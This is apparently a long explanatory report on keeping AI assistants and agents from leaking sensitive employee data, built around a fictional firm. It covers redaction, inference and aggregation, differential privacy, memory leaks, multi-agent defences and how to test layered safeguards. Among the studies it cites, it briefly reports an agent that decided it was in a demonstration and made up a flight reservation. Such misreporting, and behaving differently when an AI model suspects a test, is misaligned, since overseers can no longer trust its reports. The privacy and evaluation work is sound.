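
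The rates depend heavily on the setup. When the researchers tried four common agent frameworks without an attacker, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages between agents. In the full set of tasks, the rate was 69.3% even in the runs without attacks, so attacks can't explain the higher overall rate, although the researchers say they do. The tasks or the test system probably made the difference. A leak in a message between two agents in the same system is also less serious than one in an email to Tom, unless the other agent belongs to somebody else or staff can read its logs.

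On a set of tasks without attacks, a filter on the agent's final reply cut the leak rate in replies from 48% to 1%. The rate for internal messages and memory stayed at 31% because the filter never received that text. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rate in replies to 19%, but lowered the internal rate only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then also filtered messages and memory, masking every field that the receiving agent did not need. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of 120 tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a good reason to share the data. The firm would therefore need to write down what data each agent needs, as it does for each recipient.

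### Before the model reads or after it writes

Software can also redact the HR note before it enters the model's context. It might replace "Maria" with "Person 7" and "chemotherapy" with "medical treatment". The assistant then can't put the diagnosis into a search, a tool call or its memory, and the software can restore the name in messages to people who are allowed to know it.

HIPAA has a useful rule that the organisation must not derive such a code from information about the person or disclose how to reverse it. This excludes initials. It also excludes an employee number that the software has scrambled with a public formula, because anyone with the list of 200 numbers could scramble them all and look for a match.

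The drawback of redacting early is that it may not yet be clear what the task needs or who will receive the result. If the HR officer later asks whether Maria's treatment qualifies for a particular benefit, the phrase "medical treatment" may not be enough to answer. Lahjouji and Colaco say such methods share this limit, because a change strong enough to protect the data can also make the task fail.

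Redacting the message after it is written avoids that problem, because the software has the finished text and the list of recipients. But the model has already read everything, so the diagnosis can influence the message without appearing in it. For example, the assistant might suggest to Tom that Maria join meetings only by video until the summer. That suggestion contains no medical term for a filter to remove, but Tom may still guess that she is seriously ill.

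Direct comparisons of the two approaches seem to be scarce, but their weaknesses differ enough that the firm can use each for different details. Before the model reads anything, the software should remove details that none of the assistant's tasks require, such as national ID numbers. Before each message, tool call and memory entry, it should check details that may be shared with some recipients but not others. The officer has already said that the case must be anonymous in the managers' advice, so the software can redact the note strictly before the model reads it. It could pass on only that an employee returned from a long absence and started with two days a week.

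## When harmless answers add up to a sensitive fact

Redaction works on one message at a time, so a message that passes every check can still reveal a sensitive fact when combined with earlier messages. Query auditing deals with this for totals, because software can calculate exactly what a set of sums implies. But most facts about people don't combine by arithmetic. Tom combines them using what he knows about the firm, illness and Maria, and no software has access to all of that.

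### Inference and aggregation

Much of the early research served the US military, which had to decide what staff with a low security clearance could read. *NCSC Technical Report* 005 (1996), by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, surveyed this research for the US National Computer Security Center and separated two problems that are easy to confuse.

Inference means deducing a protected fact from permitted ones. Tom isn't allowed to know why Maria is away, but he might work it out from the firm's leave policy and her working hours after she returns. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The organisation wants to protect the collection itself, so a disclosure can happen without anyone deducing anything.

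Aggregation comes in two kinds. In data association, the link between different items is sensitive. The firm's staff list isn't secret, and neither is a list of salaries without names, but a list that matches names to salaries is. In cardinal aggregation, a large collection of records of the same kind is sensitive. The usual example is an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified even though each entry is not. The staff assistant may tell a supplier who handles invoices, but 200 such answers would show a recruiter who does what across the whole firm.

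A rule that limits quantity is often meant to prevent a particular inference. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency wants to protect by classifying its phone book. It could be the total headcount, the size of each department or the names of people with special skills, and each would need a different rule. If the firm is mainly worried that recruiters will poach its testers, it should limit answers about testers rather than the number of phone numbers it gives out.

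The survey also describes three kinds of inference channel, which differ in how certain the conclusion is. Suppose the assistant tells Tom that Maria will work two days a week at first when she returns. The firm allows this because he needs it for planning. What he can infer depends on the leave policy, which all staff can read:

- **Deductive:** The policy allows a gradual return only after medical leave. Tom can prove that Maria has been on medical leave.
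- **Abductive:** The policy allows a gradual return after medical or parental leave. Tom can complete the proof if he assumes that Maria hasn't had a child.
- **Probabilistic:** The policy allows a gradual return after any long absence, but nine in ten people who ask for one have been ill. Tom can't prove anything, but he has good reason to think that Maria has been ill too. This counts as a channel if the firm considers that likelihood too high.

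A checker that uses only formal logic would find the deductive channel but miss the other two, even though Tom would probably reach the same conclusion in all three cases.

### Four permitted answers

Suppose Lena in Finance is estimating the cost of covering long absences and uses the longest current one as an example. She may ask the assistant about it, but the assistant may not name the person. The firm has 200 staff, 40 at each of five sites, and all six members of Payments work at Mill Street. The staff directory lists everyone's site, team and hours.

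| Date | Lena's question | Answer | Staff who still fit | Uncertainty removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Which site is affected? | Mill Street | 40 | 30% |
| 5 March | Which team needs cover? | Payments | 6 | 66% |
| 10 March | For how many hours a week? | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 March | When did the absence start? | 12 January | 1 | 100% |

Maria is the only part-time member of Payments, so Lena can tell from the third answer whose absence it is. She can then link the date in the fourth answer to Maria and see that Maria has been away for two months. The firm withholds start dates from other staff to prevent them from learning this.

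The last column uses a measure that Denning and Morgenstern proposed in 1986. Let *H*(*y*) be the uncertainty about a fact *y*, and *H*ₓ(*y*) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *x*. Then

INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*ₓ(*y*)) / *H*(*y*).

The result is 0 if *x* reveals nothing about *y*, and 1 if it reveals *y* completely. For one person among *n* equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ *n*. It starts at log₂ 200, or 7.6, and falls to log₂ 6, or 2.6, after two answers. Lena is then two-thirds of the way to identifying Maria, even though a group of six satisfies the firm's minimum of five. The measure is hard to use outside simple examples like this, because the remaining uncertainty depends on what else Lena knows.

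The assistant could refuse any answer that would leave fewer than five candidates, but Lena could still identify Maria from the refusal. If the absent person worked full time, the third answer would leave five people, so the assistant would give it. Lena could therefore infer from a refusal that the person works part time. To prevent this, the assistant has to withhold every absent person's working hours from anyone who already knows the team, whether the person works full time or part time.

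None of the four answers is sensitive by itself. If Lena had asked for the start date first, she would have learned nothing about Maria from it until she also knew the team and the hours. Her estimate required only the average cost of covering a long absence, which the database could have calculated from all of last year's cases.

### Separating and relabelling fields

Database designers can often prevent data association by storing the items separately and restricting access to the link between them. The firm could keep names in one table, unnamed leave records in a second, and a list of which record belongs to whom in a third. The assistant could use the first two tables when answering anyone, but the third only when answering HR. For everyone else, it could answer general questions about leave but couldn't connect a record to Maria.

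This stops working when Lena can match the first two tables another way, for example because both contain the team and the hours. The research institute SRI International built a tool called DISSECT to find such alternative routes. It searched a database's design for pairs of tables connected by both a restricted link and an unrestricted chain of links. A person then had to decide whether both routes expressed the same relationship. A search of the design also can't show that Payments currently has only one part-time member, which could change with the next hire.

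Alternatively, the firm can relabel one of the fields that make the inference possible. If only HR could see working hours, the assistant couldn't help Lena single out Maria. But Maria's colleagues would still know that she works part time. Restricting a field also hides it from people who need it, such as anyone scheduling a meeting, and Ashby and colleagues note that it can make new inferences possible elsewhere. For one common type of inference, finding the labels that keep the most data available is NP-complete.

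The firm could avoid these choices by giving every field the label of the most sensitive combination. This would protect Maria, but Tom couldn't look up anything.

### Rules on combinations

A more precise remedy is to list the combinations that nobody may complete. The database researcher T. Y. Lin showed how such a list can guide which items to restrict. In one example, the letters stand for items that are harmless alone, and there are four sensitive combinations:

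- A, B, C
- A, C, F
- D, F, Y, Z
- E, F, G, H

Restricting items A and F blocks all four combinations, because each then lacks at least one item. Restricting C and F works equally well, so the data owner can restrict whichever pair people need less. The other items stay available to everyone.

With a disclosure record, the firm doesn't have to restrict the same items for everybody. It could list "team, hours and start date of the same absence" as a sensitive combination and let each recipient have any two of the three. Once Lena knew the team and the hours, the software would withhold the start date from her, while a colleague who knew only the team could still get it. As with audited totals, the order of Lena's questions would determine which item the software withheld. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, built a similar prototype, which changed queries according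 to such rules and the rows it had already returned.

The rule also works only if the software can link answers about the same absence. Lena might ask about "the longest current absence" one day and "the gap in Payments" on another. A database can match both phrases to the same row, but an assistant that takes its answers from emails may not be able to connect them.

Somebody has to think of the sensitive combinations in advance. The personnel database has ten fields, which make 1,013 combinations of two or more. HR could review these in a few days, and most would be obviously harmless. With 30 fields there would be more than a billion, and documents have no fixed list of fields. Ashby and colleagues leave it entirely to the data owner to identify sensitive collections, since an owner could define almost any collection as sensitive in order to protect almost any fact.

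### Limits on how much one recipient may collect

For cardinal aggregation, the simplest control is to give each person access to only part of the data. Suppose a database holds 1,000 records, and a collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The administrator can divide the records into ten blocks of 100 and let each user read three blocks. Nobody can then collect more than 300 records alone, but a user with a legitimate need for a record in a fourth block can't get it.

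The counting method by Motro, Marks and Jajodia avoids this problem, because users can choose which records to use their limit on. It counts a record once, however often the user looks it up. If the list of everyone in Building 1 is sensitive, and everyone in Division A works there, questions about Division A also count towards the limit. The researchers worked this out only for databases with a single table and queries with exact conditions, such as "building = 1".

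Choosing the threshold is hard. Ashby and colleagues discuss a company whose secret technologies somebody could guess from its employees' degrees. They ask whether the limit should be ten employees, ten per cent of them or "All employees with blue eyes?" The last option is a joke, but numerical limits can also be arbitrary, because three degrees in the same rare subject could reveal more than a hundred in accounting. Some researchers considered such limits unsound in principle.

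A patient collector can also wait for old entries to expire or split the work with a friend. Ordinary staff rarely do this, so quantity limits work better for a firm than for an intelligence agency. But these limits don't protect Maria, because four answers about one absence would never reach a sensible threshold.

### The closed-world assumption

Many researchers in this field assumed that people reason only from what the database holds, and that the facts people deduce are in the database too. They called this a closed-world assumption. It makes the problem manageable because software can compare a finite set of permitted facts with a finite set of protected ones.

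People also draw inferences from common sense, general knowledge and what they know about their field. Suppose the assistant tells Lena that Maria had every third Tuesday off before her leave began. Lena's father had chemotherapy in three-week cycles, so she recognises the pattern. The firm's database contains nothing about her father. Dobkin and colleagues allowed for users who know facts outside the database as early as 1979, but nobody can list all those facts for software to check new answers against. Ashby and colleagues report that this makes a general solution to the inference problem impossible.

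Some overlooked clues do come from the database, such as table names, the existence of a record and changes over time. A careful check could include these. If Maria's name disappears from the rota on 12 January, that reveals the start date the assistant would refuse to give.

Marks found a partial way around the assumption. Suppose the firm worries that Tom could infer "medical leave" from "gradual return" by reasoning it hasn't thought of. The software can search the personnel records for someone who had a gradual return without medical leave. If it finds one, no valid general rule leads from gradual return to medical leave, inside the database or outside it. If it finds nobody, such a rule may exist, and the firm should treat a gradual return as a clue.

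This is useful because the software doesn't need to know the reasoning, only where it starts and ends. But the guarantee seems to cover only general rules that have no exceptions. Suppose Ben had a gradual return after parental leave. The search finds him and reports no problem, but Tom, who knows that Maria has no children, can still rule out parental leave for her. The search also can't help if the database doesn't contain the conclusion. For instance, HR might record only "medical" while Tom concludes that Maria has cancer.

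### Why outside knowledge defeats any useful release

Better software can't remove this limit. Under Dalenius's definition of disclosure, preventing it entirely would mean that nobody could learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that no useful database can meet a formal version of this standard, because people may have outside knowledge.

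In her example, Terry Gross's exact height is supposed to be secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, and the average alone reveals nothing about Gross, but together they give her exact height.

Gross doesn't have to be in the database. In the same way, an average salary can reveal Maria's pay to someone who knows how her pay compares with the average, even if the firm leaves her out of the calculation.

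The proof turns this example into a recipe that works for any useful database. In its simplest form:

1. The database publishes answers that people couldn't have predicted, since otherwise it would be useless. These answers contain at least as much unpredictable information as the secret.
2. Somebody who knows the data uses the answers to calculate a key, a string of random-looking bits as long as the secret. Suppose the key is 1011 and the secret is 0110.
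3. They compare the two strings and write 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. This gives the hint 1101.
4. A person who has only the hint learns practically nothing, because without the key any secret could have produced it.
5. A person who also has the published answers can calculate the key, compare it with the hint in the same way, and recover 0110.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't help if they stay accurate enough to be useful, because some ways of calculating a key tolerate small differences. Dwork shows that access to the database raises the chance of learning a secret by at least 1 − (γ + μ + ε). γ is the chance that the recipe fails because the database is unusually large, μ is an upper limit on the chance of learning a secret from the answers without a hint, and ε measures how far the key is from perfectly random. All three can be small, so the increase can be close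 to 1.

A firm needn't worry about coded hints, because only somebody who already knew Maria's secret could write one, and that person could just tell Tom. The theorem shows that no promise can cover every possible piece of outside knowledge, but not how often such knowledge does harm. But remarks like the one about Terry Gross are common in offices, where people know who started on the same day or who earns the same as Ben. Dwork therefore proposed differential privacy, which doesn't cover what people could learn about someone without that person's own record.

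### When the agent joins the pieces itself

The database researchers imagined a person collecting answers and drawing inferences from them, but an agent with a memory can combine the facts itself before it sends anything. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, using 288 invented cases with no attacker. In each case, the sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several past conversations.

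In one case, a user called Mara has four conversations with the agent. One explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule run at a neighbourhood centre for people behind on their rent. The others mention a sequence of payments, connect it to Wickerway Circuit and give a date. Later, Mara asks the agent to write a short message to her letting office about a changed payment date. The message doesn't have to mention her rent arrears, but the agent has enough information to do so.

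The researchers ran six memory systems with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They gave the model at most five stored notes per task and told it not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. Depending on the memory system, it stated the whole sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, counting a case only if this happened in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 22.9% with the full text of all past conversations and zero without any history. These rates exclude messages that linked the person to the sensitive service but left out the place or date.

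In a further test, the researchers replaced the names and codes that linked the notes with different labels in each place they appeared. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still visible, the disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system, A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, MemGPT. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between the notes, which a filter for sensitive values would not examine.

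Yang and colleagues compared this method with four other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Full disclosure, A-Mem | Full disclosure, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details in the notes | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Removing the links between notes | 5.6% | 1.4% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
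| Giving the model only one note | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| A second model that checks the message | 0% | 0.3% | 27.8% | 28.1% |

The second model did best, but it had information about what each task permitted, which a firm would have to write down first. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks where unrelated personal information counted as a failure. Removing the links made the agent refuse about twice as often, probably because it sometimes needed them. The small model completed only about a fifth of the tasks even without a safeguard, so a safeguard's drawbacks could be quite different for a stronger model.

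### Leaks that build up over many tasks

An agent that leaks a little in each task may eventually disclose a lot. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) uses ten invented users, each with about 147 personal details. With all of a user's details in context, models wrote messages for about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. A detail counted as violated if the model ever revealed it in a task where sharing it was inappropriate.

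After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details. After 40 tasks, it had leaked 9.6%, or 25.1% when it wrote five messages for each task. If every detail were equally likely to leak on each attempt, five attempts would have leaked about 40%. The actual figure was lower because some details leak repeatedly, but repeating a request also exposes new ones.

The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details the office needed, but over five attempts it also revealed 14% of those the office shouldn't get. Stricter instructions reduced both the violations and the useful content. Adding more inappropriate details to the memory increased violations without improving the messages, which is a good reason to delete old notes.

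These figures measure a narrower problem than Maria's. The messages went to many different recipients, so no single recipient received a quarter of anyone's secrets, but in the firm, 40 tasks might all involve the same few colleagues. The researchers also counted only details that a message stated in full, not what a recipient could infer, so the real exposure is probably greater.

Training can slow the build-up considerably. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for Qwen3-4B, a small model. After 48 tasks, the original model had committed violations involving about 26% of the details, compared with about 21% for a version trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method. The figure stayed below 5% for a version trained with the paper's own method, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

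### Several agents that each give a harmless piece

Firms increasingly use separate agents for separate jobs, which can leave every agent without enough information to detect a sensitive disclosure. Suppose the expenses agent tells Lena that employee 117 claims a taxi to the hospital every third Tuesday, and the directory agent tells her that employee 117 is Maria. Lena can now link the hospital trips to Maria, but neither agent can detect this because the expenses agent has no names and the directory agent has no claims.

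Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, used 119 scenarios to test whether harmless answers from separate agents can together reveal a sensitive fact. Each agent held one table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or to purchases. In one example, John has no diagnosed heart condition, but the combined answers reveal that he has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. Other questions combined the tables for harmless purposes, and a good defence should allow these.

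They tried six defences. In the simplest, the agent reasoned about each question using only its own table. The others added a list of sensitive combinations, and most also added a log of past questions. In one, the agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and could infer. In another, a single agent voted several times on each question. In the last, the agents shared their logs and voted together. In both kinds of vote, one vote against blocked the answer.

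In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner learned nothing about the secret. The second is the share of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With a list of combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
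| With the list and a log | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Predicting what the questioner can infer | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Votes by all agents with shared logs | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With reasoning only, the two figures add up to 100% for each of Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they would for an agent that couldn't tell sensitive questions from harmless ones at all. Prediction blocked far more secrets, but it reduced harmless successes by 12 to 13 percentage points for these two models. Voting with shared logs blocked nearly as many secrets as prediction and allowed slightly more harmless questions than reasoning alone.

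GPT-5 blocked 92.1% with just the list and the log, and adding prediction raised that by only two percentage points. With a capable model, the firm might therefore get most of the benefit from good records that all its agents share.

In the test, unlike in unprompted oversharing, the questioner was trying to obtain the secret and had a correct plan from the researchers. Lena has no such plan, so she would complete a sensitive combination less often. But every defence except the simplest had a list of the combinations to protect, so the results don't show how well agents would recognise an unlisted one.

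### Letting a model predict what a recipient could infer

Prediction could cover those unlisted combinations. Before the assistant answered Lena, a second model would get the draft, her disclosure record and the staff directory. It would list what she could work out about anyone from these, and how sure she could be. The software would block the draft if she could confidently conclude something in a protected category, such as health.

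On Lena's third question, the model should detect that only Maria matches both 20 hours a week and Payments. It could also flag the free Tuesdays as a possible sign of chemotherapy, although no rule in the database connects the two. Language models are trained on a great deal of general knowledge and can already infer personal details from slight clues in a single text. They can therefore cover some of the inference channels that the closed-world assumption leaves out, including abductive and probabilistic ones that a logical check would miss.

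A model can't account for what only the recipient knows. It may recognise a three-week cycle, but it has no way to find out that Maria told Lena last summer why she would one day need a long leave. Dwork's argument applies to every method that lets useful answers through, including this one, however good the model becomes.

Predictions also go wrong when all the information is available. In the tests by Patil and colleagues, the questioner still learned at least part of the secret in 3% to 11% of sensitive scenarios. A differential privacy guarantee sets a limit that holds against any reader, whereas a model's estimate that Lena is "60% sure" is a guess about one reader. A stronger model may later find a connection that the current one missed, and the firm can't take back what the assistant has already sent.

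The block mustn't depend on whether the predicted conclusion is true, or Lena could treat every refusal as confirmation. The second model should work without access to the protected facts, and the software should block any message that leads it to a confident conclusion about somebody's health, right or wrong. This will stop some harmless messages, such as one that wrongly suggests Ben is ill, though Ben would probably want that blocked too.

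Fixed rules are safer for combinations the firm already knows about, since they don't depend on a model's judgement. Prediction is better for finding combinations that nobody has listed. When the model flags a new one and HR agrees that it is sensitive, the firm can add it to the list, and the software can then block it with a fixed rule.

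## Combining the controls and testing the result

Predictions about the recipient and rules on combinations both apply after the assistant has written a draft. A complete system also needs the earlier controls on retrieval, and the firm has to test how much all the controls catch together.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the Payments lead wants an outside contractor, Ravi, to take over Maria's testing until she is back. The lead asks the assistant to send Ravi a handover note with everything relevant. He needs the list of open tests, the steps for running them, a contact for questions, and the date his work ends.

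Maria's handover file has the tests and the steps, but also the password for the test server, a paragraph about a customer who is threatening to leave, and the sentence "Ask Ben on Tuesdays, when I'm at the hospital." According to the project plan, Maria will test on only two days a week at first when she returns. Such mixtures are realistic enough that Baek and colleagues built one of their scenarios around departing employees' files that held passwords, health details and an API key.

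| Step | Control | What it removes | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the task | Ravi's address from the supplier register, and the written scope for handovers to outsiders | Any other recipient | Ravi |
| 2. Query the database | A view with the return date | Leave reason, salary and the rest of Maria's row | 20 March |
| 3. Search documents | Source and passage filters | Mail, HR notes, the paragraph about the customer | Tests, steps, project plan, password, the sentence about Tuesdays |
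| 4. Prepare the text | Redaction before the model reads it | The password | Everything else from step 3 |
| 5. Write the draft | An instruction that names Ravi and what he may know | Nothing reliably | A draft that mentions the hospital and the two days a week |
| 6. Check the draft | Redaction for outsiders | The hospital and the Tuesdays | "Ask Ben if a test fails" |
| 7. Check earlier messages | The disclosure record | The two days a week | Tests, steps, Ben's name, 20 March |
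| 8. Send | Approval by the Payments lead | Anything the lead notices | The finished note |

The recipient's address comes from a register because agents sometimes make one up, and even a perfectly redacted message is a disclosure if it reaches a stranger. In a few of the runs by Baek and colleagues, the agent guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up.

At step 7, the record shows that Ravi already knows Maria has been away since January. A long absence followed by a gradual return suggests illness, so the firm has listed that combination, and the software removes the second half. Ravi receives this:

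> Please run the tests on the attached list by 20 March. The steps are in the second file. Ben can help if a test fails, and IT will set up your access to the test server.

The handover needs the lead's approval because the assistant reads sensitive files and writes to an outsider. *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the "rule of 2" from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Under this rule, an agent should not process uncontrolled information, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once without safeguards. If Ravi's own emails are among the sources, the handover would meet all three conditions without the lead's approval, which prevents the assistant from acting automatically.

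### Matching controls to tasks

Running all eight steps on every question would be slow, and some controls do nothing for some tasks.

| Kind of task | Example | Controls that suit it | Controls that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's record | When is Maria back? | A view or function that returns one field, the same refusal for everyone | Added noise, because a wrong date is useless |
| Group figures | What does Payments cost? | Fixed totals, a minimum group size, query auditing, and noise for large groups | Redaction, because a total contains no name to remove |
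| Summaries of documents | What do customers complain about? | Passage filters, a separate selector, redaction | Minimum group sizes, because text has no fixed columns to count |
| Messages to outsiders | Ravi's handover note | A narrow scope, redaction for that recipient, the disclosure record, human approval | Permission checks on the sender alone |

A request may belong to more than one row. If the lead also wants Ravi to know what testing costs the team, the software should treat this as a question about one person, because Maria is the only tester.

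In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the AEPD warns against "security theatre", which means adding measures without evidence that each serves its purpose. The firm therefore needs to know what each layer adds.

### How much several layers catch

Suppose that, over many requests, the sources contain 100 sensitive items that the recipients should not get. Scoping removes 60, and redaction catches 90% of the other 40, which is 36. Four get through:

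(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04, or 4%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the combined miss rate of all the layers is the product of their individual miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently.

This proviso matters if the firm measured the 90% by running redaction on all 100 items. Suppose 60 of them are plain, such as a field labelled "diagnosis", and 40 are disguised, such as the advice that Maria should avoid anyone with a cold. Redaction catches all 60 plain items and 30 of the disguised ones, so it scores 90%. But if scoping has already removed the 60 plain items, redaction catches only 30 of the remaining 40. Ten items get through, while the multiplication predicts four. The firm can avoid this error by measuring redaction on the items that scoping lets through.

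*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the assumption on 560 harmful agent actions, such as deleting a production database. The test measured whether each safeguard blocked these actions.

| Pair of safeguards | Misses of each alone | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

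The two models often missed the same actions, and using models from different companies helped little. Part of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for any model, but Yang couldn't determine how much. The tests covered harmful actions, not oversharing, so the figures won't apply exactly to oversharing. The rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases, and the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set from an area they didn't cover. Still, a firm that uses the same model to select and redact passages should expect it to overlook the remark about colds at both steps.

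One layer can also cause errors in the next. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model checked an agent's outgoing messages. When sensitive data had reached the agent unblocked, the second model treated this as evidence that the agent could share it. A checker should therefore check the draft against the written rules for the recipient, without assuming that earlier controls have approved the content.

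A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. When Yang gave the rule-based safeguard an extra set of rules, its misses fell by 20%, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. The firm can find out what a layer adds by running the same tests with and without it.

### Building an acceptance test

Before staff use the assistant, the firm should test a copy that has the same tools and permissions but invented people.

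Each planted record describes an invented person and includes details that appear nowhere else, such as a rare illness and a made-up clinic. If the clinic's name turns up in a search string, calendar note, saved memory or email, the firm knows which record it came from. Wen and colleagues similarly tagged each private item with an identifier, such as a number or title, and had a language model read the messages to find which items the agent had shared, which can catch paraphrases that a text search alone would miss.

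The details used in the test should look ordinary. A filter can easily catch a code like "SECRET-4471", so using one would overstate how well redaction works. An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In one run by Baek and colleagues, an agent that couldn't open a flight-booking site concluded that it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation.

**Matched cases.** Every fact should appear in one case where the assistant must send it and another where it must not. For example, the HR officer who arranges sick pay needs the leave reason, but Tom must not get it. Baek and colleagues used two outside partners, one that needed a customer's contract plan and payment status but not the name or address, and one that needed the name and address but not the contract details. An assistant that sends everything or nothing can't score well on a test made up of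 such pairs, because it gets only half the cases right.

**Long sequences.** The firm should also send one invented recipient dozens of answers over several simulated weeks and multiple conversations. The sequence should include Lena's four questions and the two Payments totals, in different orders. After each answer, a separate model gets everything the recipient has received, along with the staff directory, and tries to infer the planted facts. The firm can then see how many answers it takes for the model to infer a planted fact, and whether the disclosure record carries over between conversations.

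**Task success.** Every leak rate needs a measure of useful content beside it. Wen and colleagues compared safeguards for an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini in 15 scenarios:

| Safeguard | Sensitive items withheld | Permitted items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 81.2% |
| A fixed privacy instruction | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| A second model that blocks messages | 47.0% | 82.0% |
| A second model that advises the agent before it acts | 75.9% | 86.9% |

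The fixed instruction and the blocking model look equally good in the first column, but the instruction reduced permitted content by eight percentage points. The adviser probably did best because it specified what the agent could share, whereas the blocking model returned only an error. The recipient in these scenarios was trying to get the sensitive items, so the leak rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary office work.

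The firm should also count the cases that didn't test whether the assistant leaks information. For example, if the assistant never sends the email, it can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria in such cases as not applicable. For one model, these made up 19% of the safety criteria in one set of tasks. In another case, an agent had to summarise software issues without revealing secrets in them, but it read only their titles. The model that scored the run rated this safe, but the human reviewer said the agent's ability to remove secrets remained untested.

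Finally, the firm should check that its test can detect a failure. Ahn and Kim deliberately broke the rules of their investment-briefing agent to confirm that its checks would detect the violations. The firm could add the leave reason to the assistant's view in the test copy, then see whether redaction removes it and whether the test reports the extra field.

The AEPD recommends keeping a fixed set of inputs with known correct results, which it calls golden tests, and rerunning them when a component changes. The firm should also run them on a schedule, because it may not hear about every change. Yang requested one version of a model and found that the provider had used an older version for 50 of 112 batches. In most of these, only a field in the provider's response revealed the switch.

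### What the results prove

Suppose the assistant leaks nothing in 300 independent cases. If its true leak rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that is about 5%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no leaks, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a leak. A single leak in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

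If the assistant sends 500 messages a week, a 1% limit still allows five leaks. The limit holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble the firm's real work. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 runs, but if each scenario always turns out the same way, the firm has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

Nobody can read thousands of messages closely, so a language model usually does the scoring, and its errors distort the count. Its sensitivity is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean outputs that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction from epidemiology:

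true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the model has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity and flags 6% of outputs, the true leak rate is 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 outputs, there would be about 34 real leaks, and the model would flag 31 of them. It would also wrongly flag 29 of the 966 clean outputs, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

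The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the firm has to estimate from a sample labeled by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested its scoring model on 94 negative examples, and the model got 3 wrong. With a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 9%. At 90% sensitivity, a flag rate of 6% would then fit a true leak rate from zero to about 6%. If the flag rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero.

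The correction is also less stable for weaker scoring models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the correction's variance grows with 1/*J*², where *J* is the denominator in the correction formula. If *J* fell from 0.87 to 0.5, the variance would roughly triple. The formula assumes that the scoring model is equally accurate on all outputs. This assumption fails if people labelled obvious leaks but the assistant mostly reveals information through hints. When leaks are rare, it is safer to have people read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest.

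High agreement with human reviewers doesn't show that a scoring model catches leaks. In the test by Baek and colleagues, the scoring model agreed with people on 95.6% of the criteria in Korea's runs and 99.3% in Singapore's, which is encouraging for narrow factual questions. But if only 3% of outputs contain a leak, a model that never flags anything would still agree with people 97% of the time.

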